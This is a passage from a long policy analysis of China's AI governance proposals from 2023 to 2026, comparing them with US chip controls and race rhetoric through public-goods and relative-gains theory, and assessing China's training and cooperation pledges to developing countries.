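- On innovation, he encouraged open source and the use of AI across old and new industries.
- On security, he asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and for AI to remain under human control.
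- On culture, he said that AI should not wear away the diversity of civilizations, and that humanity's common values should shape the values of AI.
- On governance, he asked countries to coordinate their strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree on a global framework "at an early date".

The observation on culture is the most distinctive. The 2025 plan mentioned the diversity of civilization in only part of one sentence about data, but now it was one of four main themes. A community with few speakers could use the idea to demand models that work in its language, while a government could use it to justify blocking foreign models whose answers it dislikes.

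The observations give nobody a specific task, but the pledges that follow them commit China to action. Xi promised that by 2031 China would offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups and give 30 countries access to a weather-warning system. Anyone can count the results, though Xi did not mention a budget. These pledges are more specific than anything in the 2023, 2024 or 2025 texts.

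Two Chinese action plans came out on the day of the speech. According to Xinhua's *China issues action plan on AI cooperation, development* (2026), the state planning commission and other departments issued one on cooperation and development. According to Xinhua's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance* (2026), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology "guided" the other, the International AI Ethics Governance Action Plan, together with "relevant parties". The wording leaves it unclear who wrote that plan.

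The ethics plan covers five areas. Countries should:

- apply ethical rules throughout an AI system's life, from design to retirement;
- sort risks into categories and levels and treat them accordingly;
- create rules that they can adapt quickly;
- divide responsibility among the companies along the supply chain;
- encourage a favourable climate in society.

MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* (2026) reports that the plan's full text, published five days after the announcement, proposes separate treatment for AI agents and for AI in physical machines.

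In this case a named ministry has taken on the follow-up. It plans to work with international organizations, help developing countries govern AI ethically, and promote open tools that explain a model's decisions, protect privacy or correct bias. It also mentions the rights of women, children, older people and people with disabilities. Xinhua's account includes no date, budget or partner organization.

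The same news agency's Chinese and English reports describe the plan slightly differently. In the Chinese report, *《国际人工智能伦理治理行动计划》发布*, Zhou and Yang (2026) call it an important public good (公共产品, literally "public product") that China provides to the world. In the English report, the drafters had "the global public good in mind", so the public good is their motive rather than something China supplies.

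The ministry had recently worked on the same subject at home. In April 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026) reported on a pilot guideline for ethics reviews from the ministry and nine other departments. In *China's new AI rules*, a lawyer's analysis of three regulatory developments that July, Zhao (2026) sees a shift in China from broad principles to detailed rules for particular kinds of AI. The international plan still consists largely of principles. A government that wanted to put it into practice could use the Chinese rules as a model, and this may become the main way the plan has influence.

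### What stayed and what changed

| Subject | 2023 initiative | 2024 declaration | 2025 plan | 2026 speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sovereignty | Duty to respect "national sovereignty" | Word absent, but a right to "independent development" | In the preamble and point 11 | Word absent |
| Development | "Equal emphasis" with security | First and longest part | Most of the 13 points | "New engine of world economic growth" |
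| United Nations | Place to discuss a new institution | "Main channel" | "Main channel" | "Important role" |
| Technological monopoly | Explicit opposition | "Avoid technical barriers" | "Reduce and remove technology barriers" | No "solo performance by a single country" |
| Privacy | Included | Included | Points 6, 9 and 10 | Absent |
| Discrimination against people | Ethnicity, belief, nationality, gender | Only "discriminatory and exclusive data training" | Bias in data and algorithms | Absent |
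| Military AI | Restraint by major countries | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Effects on jobs | Absent | Included | Absent | Absent |

Development is the only theme that all the documents emphasize equally. The explicit attack on monopolies appears only in 2023, and later texts use softer language about barriers. China hasn't necessarily dropped the criticism. In November 2025, it submitted the 2023 initiative to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development as its contribution on AI (China, 2025). A month earlier, a Chinese consul general in Russia had published an article accusing some Western countries of "technological hegemony". China therefore seems to choose its tone by occasion, using milder wording in texts it wants a conference to endorse.

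The same caution applies to Xi's wording on the United Nations. The day after WAICO was founded outside the UN system, he referred to the UN's "important role", a weaker phrase than "main channel". But one adjective in a ceremonial speech is thin evidence that China now wants the UN to do less, and the chair's statement from the same conference backed both of the new UN bodies.

The 2023 request for restraint in military AI does not recur in any of the later texts, although the subject became more urgent in those years. China has also declined to endorse the statements from international meetings on military AI in Seoul in 2024 and in Spain in early 2026. The United States did not endorse the Spanish statement either.

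### What "respect for sovereignty" permits and forbids

Under the 2023 initiative, anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty. For example, a company that offers a chatbot abroad should follow the law of the place where people use it. The Chinese original, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *全球人工智能治理倡议*, is stricter than the official English version. It adds that suppliers should accept the other country's legal jurisdiction (接受他国法律管辖). Under that wording, a foreign company could not refuse a local order by arguing that only its home country's courts have authority over it.

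At home, the principle of sovereignty leaves a government free to decide which AI systems people may use, which data must stay in the country and what a chatbot may tell its users about politics or religion. It does not favour strict or lax rules. A government exercises sovereignty in this sense when it orders a chatbot to conceal a massacre, and so does the European Union when it applies its AI Act, with its safeguards for individuals, to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe.

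The initiative also forbids outsiders to use AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, interfere in a country's "internal affairs, social systems and social order" or endanger its sovereignty. The Chinese wording refers to using *advantages* in AI technology (技术优势), so it is aimed primarily at states with a technological lead. The Shanghai Declaration also calls for respect for religious and cultural traditions and values.

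None of these terms has a definition, so their meaning depends largely on who interprets them. A fake video of a candidate, made abroad and released just before an election, would count as interference under almost any interpretation. A foreign chatbot that gave accurate information about a banned opposition party might also count if the government that banned the party decides what disturbs social order.

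The rule for suppliers does not cover a refusal to supply, such as the United States blocking chip sales to China, because no product is provided. China instead objects to such measures as barriers and coercion. A state that restricts its own exports could even claim to be exercising its sovereignty, and the Chinese texts contain no rule for resolving the conflict between that claim and every country's equal right to develop AI.

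Under the 2023, 2024 and 2025 texts, states should respect international law, so sovereignty does not formally override it. A government that has ratified a human-rights treaty remains bound by it. But the three texts mention no such treaty, and the words "human rights" do not appear in them or in Xi's speech.

### The rights criticism and the replies to it

Yaqiu Wang's *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Jamestown Foundation, 2026) makes the fullest case against this approach. She argues that China's proposals put the state first, leave out important individual rights, and accompany the export of models with Chinese censorship built in. If many countries accept the proposals, she expects governments to gain discretion at the expense of the people they govern.

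Wang's first charge is that China gives little attention to anyone other than states. She is right about the distribution of authority, since the texts give other participants no power. An association of journalists, for example, could attend a forum or answer a survey, but it would have no right to inspect a system, lodge a complaint or receive a reply. Her article may understate how often the texts mention these participants, however. The 2023 initiative welcomes companies, research institutes, civil organizations and individuals, the 2024 declaration proposes public consultation, and the title of point 13 in the 2025 plan includes the word "multi-stakeholder".

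She also objects that China makes no commitment to freedom of expression or access to information, and none of the texts contains one. The 2023 initiative comes closest, listing "democracy, and freedom" among humanity's common values. The 2024 declaration includes a decision to fight disinformation and the manipulation of public opinion. It refers to "international and domestic legal frameworks" as a limit but does not explicitly protect speech, so a government with restrictive laws could cite the declaration when it removes its critics' posts.

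The texts do protect individuals by covering privacy and discrimination, and Wang herself quotes the passage on privacy in the 2025 plan. This doesn't answer her point about expression, since a state can guard medical records carefully and still jail people for what they write. The 2023 and 2024 texts condemn the "illegal" collection of personal information, so surveillance that a national law authorizes would fall outside them. Point 9 of the 2025 plan goes further by applying privacy protection to the public sector, but it too sets no limit on what a government may lawfully collect.

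The passages on discrimination are strongest in 2023, when China named ethnicity, belief, nationality and gender as grounds. Wang contrasts such principles with China's conduct at home, citing an Australian Strategic Policy Institute report which found that China uses language models for minority languages to deepen its surveillance of ethnic minorities. Such surveillance would be hard to reconcile with the 2023 wording, but the texts provide no body to hear complaints.

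China's scholars prefer to defend the initiative on the question of who may take part. *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), a commentary from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, praises the initiative for respecting different paths of development and for refusing to use governance for technological containment. If only countries that met the standards of a liberal democracy could help write rules on AI, most states would have no say, and the rules would not reach many of the places where people use the technology.

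This argument is persuasive about membership, but less so as an excuse for leaving out freedom of expression, because a text can include a right without excluding the states that violate it. More than 170 states, many of them far from democratic, are parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which protects expression. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted by consensus, also contains human rights commitments. In its own plan, China urges everyone to fulfil that compact, so it indirectly endorses those commitments even though the plan's 13 points omit them.

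Cooperation with China also comes with political conditions. Wang quotes a China–Africa action plan in which the African side "adheres to the one-China principle", the position that Taiwan is part of China, and offers firm support on China's "core interests". The plan covers relations in general, not just AI, but it shows that a country can avoid a test of its democratic values and still face a different political test.

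Some of Wang's evidence that China's conduct doesn't match its words is weaker. She points out that China did not sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but China cannot join without a unanimous invitation, so this is little evidence of whether it would be willing to. China's refusals to endorse texts on military AI are better evidence, since dozens of other countries endorsed the one in Seoul.

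The charge that Chinese models are censored concerns products more than declarations. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers and users to "adhere to core socialist values" and to prevent content that incites subversion or damages the national image. According to Wang, developers comply by keeping sensitive material out of the training data and filtering what the model produces. Testers have found that leading Chinese models refuse or evade questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, Xinjiang, Taiwan or Xi, or answer with the official position. Three European assessments also found distorted answers about Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

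A developer abroad who downloads such a model can retrain it, but some of its political bias might remain. Wang cites two studies by the China Media Project. In one, some companies offering a DeepSeek model outside China tried to remove its political bias, with mixed success, while others did not try. In the other, a chatbot for Ugandan languages built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 repeated Chinese positions on China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The Chinese positions very probably came from Qwen. The softened criticism is harder to trace, because the local developers' data or choices could also have caused it. Comparing the chatbot with a version built on a non-Chinese model would help to separate Qwen's influence from the developers'.

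Chinese officials could answer that American models reflect American assumptions, and that Xi's observation on culture is aimed at this problem, but the argument applies equally to Chinese models. Under the 2023 initiative, a supplier must obey the law of the country it serves and may not use AI to manipulate opinion there. If a Chinese company knowingly sold a model that steered Ugandans' views of China, Uganda could cite the initiative in its objection.

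## Public goods and zero-sum competition as two accounts of AI

China's proposals rest on the view, stated in Chinese documents, that AI is an "international public good", which all countries can share. Many American documents instead describe AI as a race that one country will win. Economists and political scientists have defined both ideas, and their definitions help show which parts of AI each idea fits.

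### What economists mean by a public good

The American economist Paul Samuelson gave the standard definition of a public good in 1954. If ten people share a loaf of bread, their portions add up to the loaf (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀ = X), but ten ships steering by a lighthouse can each use all of its light (xᵢ = X for each ship). Economists call the light non-rival because one ship's use leaves no less for the others. Later economists, notably Richard Musgrave, added that the supplier of a public good cannot easily exclude anyone, even people who refuse to pay.

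A television channel is non-rival too, since an extra viewer costs the broadcaster almost nothing. But the broadcaster can encrypt the signal and sell subscriptions, which makes the channel a club good, a concept James Buchanan developed in 1965. Inge Kaul, Isabelle Grunberg and Marc Stern extended the theory across borders in *Global Public Goods*, a 1999 book for the United Nations Development Programme. They said a global public good must benefit more than one group of countries, many parts of the population, and people alive now without harming later generations. The eradication of smallpox qualifies, because everyone is safe from the disease whether or not their government helped pay for the campaign.

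"AI" covers several types of good.

| Part of AI | Does one person's use leave less for others? | Can the supplier exclude people? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | No | No | Public |
| An open-weight model, once released | No | Hardly | Close to public |
| A closed model sold by subscription | Little, until the servers are full | Yes | Club |
| Chips and data-centre time | Yes | Yes | Private |
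| A place on a training course | Yes | Yes | Private |
| A storm warning broadcast to a whole country | No | Not within the country | Public, for that country |

Research and open-weight models come closest to China's description of AI as a global public good. But a model is useless without chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about 20 H200s, high-end chips from the American company Nvidia. A ministry in a poor country could download the model for free and still be unable to use it.

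### How Chinese documents use the phrase

Chinese writers use the term "public good" in two senses, one of which is that AI itself is the good. The preamble of the 2025 action plan describes AI as a potential international public good that benefits humanity. After the 2026 conference, the French business-school professor Hervé Azoulay wrote in *Beyond competition* (Global Times, 2026) that AI "should be regarded as a global public good".

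In the other sense, public goods are things that China supplies. Xi told the Shanghai audience that China was "always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He then mentioned his 2023 initiative, the China-sponsored UN resolution on capacity building, two Chinese plans for international cooperation, and WAICO.

The 2023 initiative meets Samuelson's definition of a public good because anyone can read it and copy from it, and one person's use leaves no less for others, though such a text is worth little until governments act on it. WAICO is closer to a club good because states have to join. The training places that Xi promised in the same speech are private goods that China gives away, since a place taken by an engineer from Laos is not available to one from Ghana.

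The Chinese usage also gives the supplier a larger role. In economics, a lighthouse is a public good no matter who built it. Xi introduced his list with the words "as a responsible major country", which presented supplying public goods as evidence of China's good conduct. Calling the same things aid would have suggested a donor and a dependant, which would not have suited an organization whose members are formally equal.

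Azoulay's version is mainly about fairness, and he wants all humanity to share the benefits of AI. Xi made a related point when he called AI an asset containing "humanity's collective wisdom". Developers train models on text and research from many countries, which is a reason to share the results. But a public good does not have to benefit people equally (a lighthouse helps sailors more than farmers), and it can be easy to exclude people from a good even if it draws on everybody's work.

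The claim that AI is a global public good is more convincing as a proposal than as a description. In her later work, Kaul stressed that societies often choose whether a good is public. A company that publishes its model's weights, for example, chooses to turn a club good into something close to a public one. On this reading, Chinese officials are asking governments and companies to make more of AI public, and their proposal can be judged by how much China itself opens up. China's record is mixed. Several Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, but the 2025 action plan limits open sharing to "non-sensitive" technology.

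### Why a large state pays

If those who don't pay for a good can't be excluded from it, nobody has much reason to pay. Suppose ten states can each pay 1 towards something they all need, such as a shared database of AI accidents. Each payment gives every state, including the one that paid, a benefit worth 0.3. The group gains 3 at a cost of 1, so the payment is worthwhile for the ten together. But the state that pays gets back only 0.3 and loses 0.7. This is true whatever the other nine do, so no state pays.

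All ten states would have done better if they had all paid, because each would have received 3 for its 1, a net gain of 2. But if the other nine pay, the tenth gains 2.7 by not paying and only 2 by paying. Economists call this free riding, and a promise to contribute does not prevent it unless something makes the promise binding.

Now suppose one state is so large, or has so many data centres, that it gets 1.2 from its own contribution of 1. It will contribute even if no other state does, because it has a net gain of 0.2. The other nine receive 0.3 each, or 2.7 in total, without contributing.

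Mancur Olson described this situation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that a group is much more likely to get its public good if one member values it enough to bear the whole cost, and that the small members then tend to exploit the large one. With Richard Zeckhauser, he used the argument to explain why the United States paid a disproportionate share of NATO's defence costs.

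Charles Kindleberger applied similar reasoning to the world economy. In *The World in Depression* (1973), he argued that the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long because no country stabilized the system by keeping its market open to other countries' unsold goods, lending abroad in bad times and rescuing banks in a panic. Britain could no longer do this, and the United States was not yet willing to.

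A single leader is not strictly necessary. In the game above, four ordinary states that committed to paying together would also each receive 1.2. But they would have to negotiate an agreement and then trust each other to keep it, while a large state can start on its own.

Perhaps only 0.5 of the large state's 1.2 benefit from the database comes from fewer accidents, and the other 0.7 comes from influence. The state that pays can decide where the office is, which incidents count and whose software the members use. Other governments then train their staff on that software, and after a few years switching would be expensive. So China could have good reason to pay for international AI bodies without being unusually generous or plotting anything.

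Influence depends partly on being able to withhold something. China cannot take back a model that a Kenyan company has already downloaded, although Chinese developers could keep the next version to themselves. China can much more easily withdraw a training place, a maintenance contract or access to a data centre. A government that wants influence therefore has a reason to supply club and private goods, even if it calls them public. Xi's July offers were of this kind because China chooses who receives them.

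### The race in American documents

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025 under the heading "Winning the Race", states the competitive account most directly. It says the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race, which had a recognized winner.

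America's AI Action Plan also aims to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". Free riding is a problem only where the supplier cannot exclude people, so the complaint implies that part of American AI already behaves like a public good. Chinese engineers can use research papers, published methods and open software just as American engineers can. The plan would restrict access to more of the technology, while Chinese officials say they want more of it to be public.

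Academic writers have made the same case. Williams (2025), in the policy journal The Washington Quarterly, describes a contest between two powers for "global dominance of the principal instruments of national competitiveness". Williams also expects AI to become an ordinary technology like electricity or the internet. The comparison with electricity weakens the argument about dominance, because many countries grew rich using electricity and none came to dominate it. The internet supports the argument better, since a few American companies gained control of much of its business.

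Strictly, a contest is zero-sum only if the two sides' gains and losses always cancel out, so that no agreement could leave both better off. In the White House's plan, only the contest over who leads is zero-sum, since two countries cannot both be first. The White House also predicts new drugs, materials and scientific discoveries, and a Chinese patient can take an American drug without making an American patient sicker.

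### The case for chip controls, and Xi's objection

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Supporters of the controls point out that the most capable models have military as well as commercial uses, and that training them takes enormous numbers of advanced chips. A government has a better chance of slowing a rival's progress by restricting chips than by restricting research papers, because ideas and software cross borders easily, while a chip is a physical object that one customer uses at a time. America and its close allies also hold what the White House calls "near-monopolies" on many parts of the production process.

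Chinese companies can still rent chips in other countries. The US Commerce Department tried to close this route with a rule issued on 16 November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. The rule applies worldwide and also requires licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for many American-owned customers.

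The department added the five countries because of a higher than normal risk that chips would be diverted, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The best-known suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that American officials were investigating over Nvidia chips that may have reached China.

Xi objected to such controls as "overstretching" national security and asked countries to oppose "placing one country's security over that of others". He has a point that the controls are broad. The same chip can train a weather model or help select military targets, and an official inspecting it cannot tell which it will do. Washington therefore restricts computing power in general, and Chinese hospitals and universities lose access along with the army. The November rule also puts new burdens on five countries that the United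 States does not treat as enemies, one of which sent its prime minister to the Shanghai opening.

But Xi did not explain how to distinguish a genuine security concern from an overstretched one. *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reports that China has restricted exports to American defence companies in response to US sanctions on Chinese technology firms. One possible test is whether a restriction would still make sense if the product had no military use. If it would, its purpose is at least partly commercial. American controls do not clearly pass this test, because the White House gives both economic and military reasons for wanting to lead in AI.

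Some American critics say the controls do not work as intended. An analysis in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that chip shortages make Chinese companies more dependent on state resources, and so more willing to follow the state's priorities. Ng and Chan also report that American-led restrictions have spurred China to develop its own technology. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed part of this in November 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he said that the H200 was the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few while the country built its own supply. He added that China was probably many years behind.

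Both sides could be right, because export controls can hold China back now and also lead it to stop needing American chips sooner. Which effect matters more depends on how soon that happens and how much the United States gains from its lead in the meantime.

### Wong and Fedasiuk on the threat to American firms

Most of the American argument concerns chips and models. Wong and Fedasiuk, fellows at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, extend it to the forums in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026). They write that China has positioned itself as a "public goods provider" in AI governance, and they expect it to gain diplomatically even if its proposals are more symbolic than practical.

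Their main concern is commercial. Under a Chinese standard known as TC260-003, a developer must sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5 per cent contain "illegal and negative" information. In practice, this keeps out material that the Communist Party finds inconvenient. If other countries adopted similar rules, an American company would have to choose in each country between building a separate version of its model, staying out of the market, and suppressing answers and accepting the damage to its reputation. Chinese companies would already have the systems they needed to comply.

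Wong and Fedasiuk see several ways for Chinese rules to spread, including technical standards bodies and agreements with regional groups. They consider infrastructure sales the most important. A ministry that buys Chinese equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules for convenience. They count more than $22 billion of Chinese investments and contracts in digital infrastructure across 106 countries since 2017.

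The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence is mostly about what could happen. It includes joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia and efforts to translate Chinese technical standards for Southeast Asia, but no example of a foreign government that requires the 4,000-item test. The best evidence offered that foreign rules can hurt American companies comes from the European Union, where Apple and Meta delayed products, but the EU did not copy its rules from China.

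They probably also overstate the advantage for Chinese companies, because governments differ in what they want to censor. A model that avoids the Tiananmen crackdown would still need new filters for a country that bans criticism of its king. The Chinese developer would have a real advantage in knowing how to build them.

Wong and Fedasiuk write that the laboratories, safety assessments and datasets in the 2025 action plan risk excluding American competitors "by design". The plan's text excludes nobody, and it asks all leading AI countries to help with capacity building. American companies could still lose out in practice if Chinese companies supplied all the equipment. But Wong and Fedasiuk also recommend that the United States take part in multilateral work on AI governance and shape it. That advice would make little sense if any gain for multilateral institutions were a loss for America.

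### American policy in late 2026

In November 2026, American policy still treated AI as a race. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, welcomed the new chip rule, saying that America's best AI chips were "not for sale to our foremost enemy" and that he hoped the rule would protect America's lead (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

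Three days later, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but that governments had to manage its bad elements carefully. Reports differ on what he said next. Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House press pool reports, has "robust" instead of "globalist". "Globalist" would mean he was objecting to international rules like those China promotes, while "robust" would cover strict domestic laws as well.

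The administration was meanwhile making limited agreements with China. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had also agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention an agreement about military decisions. No joint text has appeared, so the evidence for that agreement comes from the American side.

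Bessent said that the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", and in the same interview he urged American laboratories to keep their lead. He also said that the United States wanted to reduce its economic risks from China without cutting ties. This position is more selective than talk of a race suggests, since the administration still licenses sales of second-tier chips to China.

### Relative gains

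A state can refuse a deal that would benefit it. Joseph Grieco, an American political scientist, explained why in 1988. In his formula, the value of a deal to a state is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state worries about its partner getting ahead.

Suppose a deal gives the United States 3 and China 5. Its value to American officials is 3 − 2k, where k is the weight they put on the gap of 2. If they don't care about the gap, k is 0 and the deal is worth 3. With k = 1, it is worth 1, so they should still accept. With k = 2, it is worth −1, so they should refuse, even though they would give up a gain of 3. The break-even point is k = 1.5.

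Grieco thought that k depends on the relationship and the subject. It is higher between long-standing adversaries than between allies, and higher for weapons than for wheat. An American official could therefore welcome British progress in AI and fear the same progress in China. Moolenaar's use of the word "enemy" implies a very high k.

Partners can respond to a gap in gains by changing the terms of the deal. If China gave up 0.2 of its gain to the United States, the United States would gain 3.2 and China 4.8. With k = 2, the deal would then be worth zero to the United States. A slightly larger concession would make it attractive to the United States and still leave China with a gain of almost 4.8. Concern about relative gains therefore makes agreement harder to reach and changes how the partners divide the benefits, but it doesn't make agreement impossible.

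Duncan Snidal replied to Grieco's school in 1991 that the problem shrinks as the number of states grows. Suppose the deal takes place in a world of ten states and the other eight gain nothing. The United States falls 2 behind China but moves 3 ahead of each of the others. The other nine states, including China, gain about 0.56 on average, so the United States improves its position relative to that average. A country that turned down every deal in which its partner did better would fall behind all the countries that kept trading.

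As Snidal recognized, his argument is weakest when two powers matter far more to each other than other countries do. The most advanced AI models come mainly from the United States and China, and American officials worry much more about a gain for China than about one for Peru. But his argument works well for most members of WAICO. Cambodia has little reason to care whether China gains more from a training programme than Cambodia does, because Cambodia was never competing with China to lead in AI. It has more reason to care what its neighbours receive. This helps explain why dozens of governments could join an organization that many in Washington regard as a rival's project.

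### How well the accounts fit each government

Chinese writers present WAICO as the opposite of American policy. Josef Gregory Mahoney, a professor in Shanghai, wrote in Global Times that the organization "rejects the logic of technological barriers and zero-sum games". But China's domestic plans also aim for leadership in AI. The 2017 strategy set a goal of first place by 2030, and the current five-year plan prioritises AI as part of a push for self-reliance. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes China's effort to develop the whole range of AI technology, from chips to applications, and notes that the country's military has long wanted AI for defence and attack.

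Chinese commentators also describe AI as a race. Before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, Asia Times (2026) reported that state media and commentators in China attributed the invitation to American fears that China was gaining the upper hand in the "global AI race". They cited the partnerships formed in Shanghai as a reason for those fears, which suggests they saw the forums as helping China compete.

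China may not be running the same race as the United States. According to Brookings, Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for artificial general intelligence, a system that could match people at nearly any intellectual task. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the American story of a race may rest on a misreading of Chinese priorities. A country can want leading industries without believing that the competition has a single end point. But the stated goal does not show how China would act if general intelligence came within reach, and Chinese companies already compete to build the most capable models.

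American documents are not purely competitive either. The White House's plan offers the full range of American AI, including hardware, models and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". This is nearly a textbook club good, since countries outside the alliance do not get the offer. The Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines*, a comparison of the two countries' 2025 plans, finds that the American plan treats partners largely as potential customers or as obstacles to bring into line. The plan proposes tariffs and other penalties for allies that sell China what the United States withholds.

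The same plan also encourages companies to release open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download. It aims for American open models to become global standards and sees "geostrategic value" in this. Semafor's *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026) similarly interprets China's support for open models as a challenge to American dominance. Both governments therefore want to gain influence by supplying something close to a public good, as one would expect from Olson and Kindleberger's reasoning. The main difference is in how they describe this practice.

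### Where interests conflict and where they overlap

AI is zero-sum in some uses, where one country's gain directly harms its rival, but in others both countries gain or lose together.

| Area | What a Chinese gain means for the United States | Where both could still benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Military advantage | Less security | Preventing accidental escalation |
| Market share | Lost sales, unless the market grows | Trade in goods that neither considers sensitive |
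| Technical standards | Costs for firms that used another design | Products that work together |
| Accident prevention | Fewer accidents that could spread to America | Sharing reports and test methods |
| Disease | Earlier detection and new treatments | Almost everything except knowledge useful for weapons |
| Weather warning | Better forecasts and fewer deaths abroad | Almost everything |

Governments already sort their business roughly this way. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* notes that the two countries' new Board of Trade appears to deal with "non-sensitive goods", which leaves out advanced chips, AI, military technology and export controls. This separation lets the two governments agree on soybeans while they argue about semiconductors, but the board cannot trade a concession on one for a concession on the other.

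The boundary between public goods and zero-sum competition is not always clear. A method for finding flaws in software can protect a power station or help someone attack it, and a biological model that speeds up vaccine research might also help to design a pathogen. Even weather forecasts have military uses. In Grieco's terms, k, a state's sensitivity to gaps in gains, rises when a state can turn its gain into military force, so cooperation is easiest where gains are hard to use that way. States can also cooperate within an area of conflict. Rival armies compete to build better AI systems, but they share an interest in preventing those systems from starting a war that no commander intended.

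The areas of overlap also differ in how many countries have to contribute. In the game with ten states, contributions add up. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that some public goods work differently. For a weather model, the best single effort matters most, because one country can build a good system and let the others use it. He compared another type of good to the dikes around a low island, where the sea floods everyone if one landowner neglects a stretch, however high the neighbours have built.

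Preventing AI accidents is more like maintaining the dikes. If one developer releases a system that attacks computer networks around the world, the other developers' care helps only a little. A large state acting alone, as in Kindleberger's account, could give the world a weather-warning system, but it could not make AI safe without the cooperation of the other countries that build the most powerful models. A forum that China runs without the United States can therefore do much more to improve storm warnings than to prevent AI accidents.

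## What China offers developing countries and what has been delivered

In July 2026, Xi Jinping offered developing countries the MAZU weather-warning system, 5,000 training places, and AI centres with six regional groups (Fortune, 2026). Chinese ministries have also promised affordable computing power, and Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models for free.

### The plans behind the offers

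Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All at a UN meeting in September 2024. The plan covers infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training, data, and safety (Wang, 2024, *Promoting Development for All and Bridging the AI Divide*). China committed to very little in four of these areas, saying only that it was "ready to" work with other countries. For training, however, Wang promised ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025.

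A year later China proposed the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative ("AI+" in the official English). In Xinhua's *Full text* (2025), China called on all countries to run five "campaigns", on public well-being, technology, industry, culture and talent. The first would include bringing AI-assisted diagnosis and telemedicine to remote regions. China offered no money, equipment or places on courses.

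Chinese writers still credit the initiative with projects. In an article for the World Internet Conference (2026), a research fellow at Fudan University describes 5,300 hectares of farmland in Mozambique where farmers use drones and Chinese satellite navigation, "smart mining" in Tajikistan, urban security systems in Pakistan, and a translation centre that Chinese and Malaysian companies built for more than 130 languages. The initiative was only eight months old when the article appeared, and some of this work is probably older, since Huawei was already installing a network of police cameras in the Pakistani city of Lahore in 2016. The projects show that Chinese companies and agencies are active in these countries, but the initiative may have done little more than group their work under one name.

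The Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development came out on the day of Xi's speech. Xinhua's *AI Cooperation and Development Action Plan Released* (2026) lists its eight areas, and the Chinese text in Beijing News (2026) fills them in:

- **Data:** secure channels for moving data across borders in some fields, and shared text collections in many languages.
- **Computing power:** connected data centres, and affordable computing services for developing countries.
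- **Open source:** shared models, algorithms and tools, with common rules on compliance and safety.
- **Applications:** a platform for industrial cooperation, and more use of AI in health care, farming, education and government.
- **Talent:** joint training of specialists, and common occupational standards and skills certificates.
- **Rules:** technical standards that work together.
- **Safety:** shared information on cyber threats, and cooperation in emergencies.
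- **Ethics:** privacy, human control, and the removal of racist and other bias from algorithms.

The plan also includes joint work on AI's effects on jobs, but it sets no dates or funding amounts. Trivium China, a research firm that follows Chinese policy, called the plan "unmistakably the new body's to-do list" in *New Action Plan details China's Global South AI push* (2026). Trivium means WAICO, which the plan does not name. If Trivium is right, some of the plan's funding could eventually come from WAICO's budget instead of Chinese ministries.

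### The 5,000 training places

Five thousand course places over five years is 1,000 a year, or seven or eight people per country each year if they are spread evenly over about 130 developing countries. That is about enough to staff one office in a ministry. The courses are also short. If each lasted a week, the 5,000 places would provide about 96 person-years of training in total.

At a summit with African leaders in Yokohama in August 2025, Japanese Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba pledged to train 30,000 people in AI over three years. That averages 10,000 a year for Africa alone, ten times what China has promised annually for the whole developing world. The gap in actual teaching could be smaller if many of Japan's trainees take short or online courses. India's technical training programme, which covers many subjects besides AI, has offered roughly 10,000 places a year.

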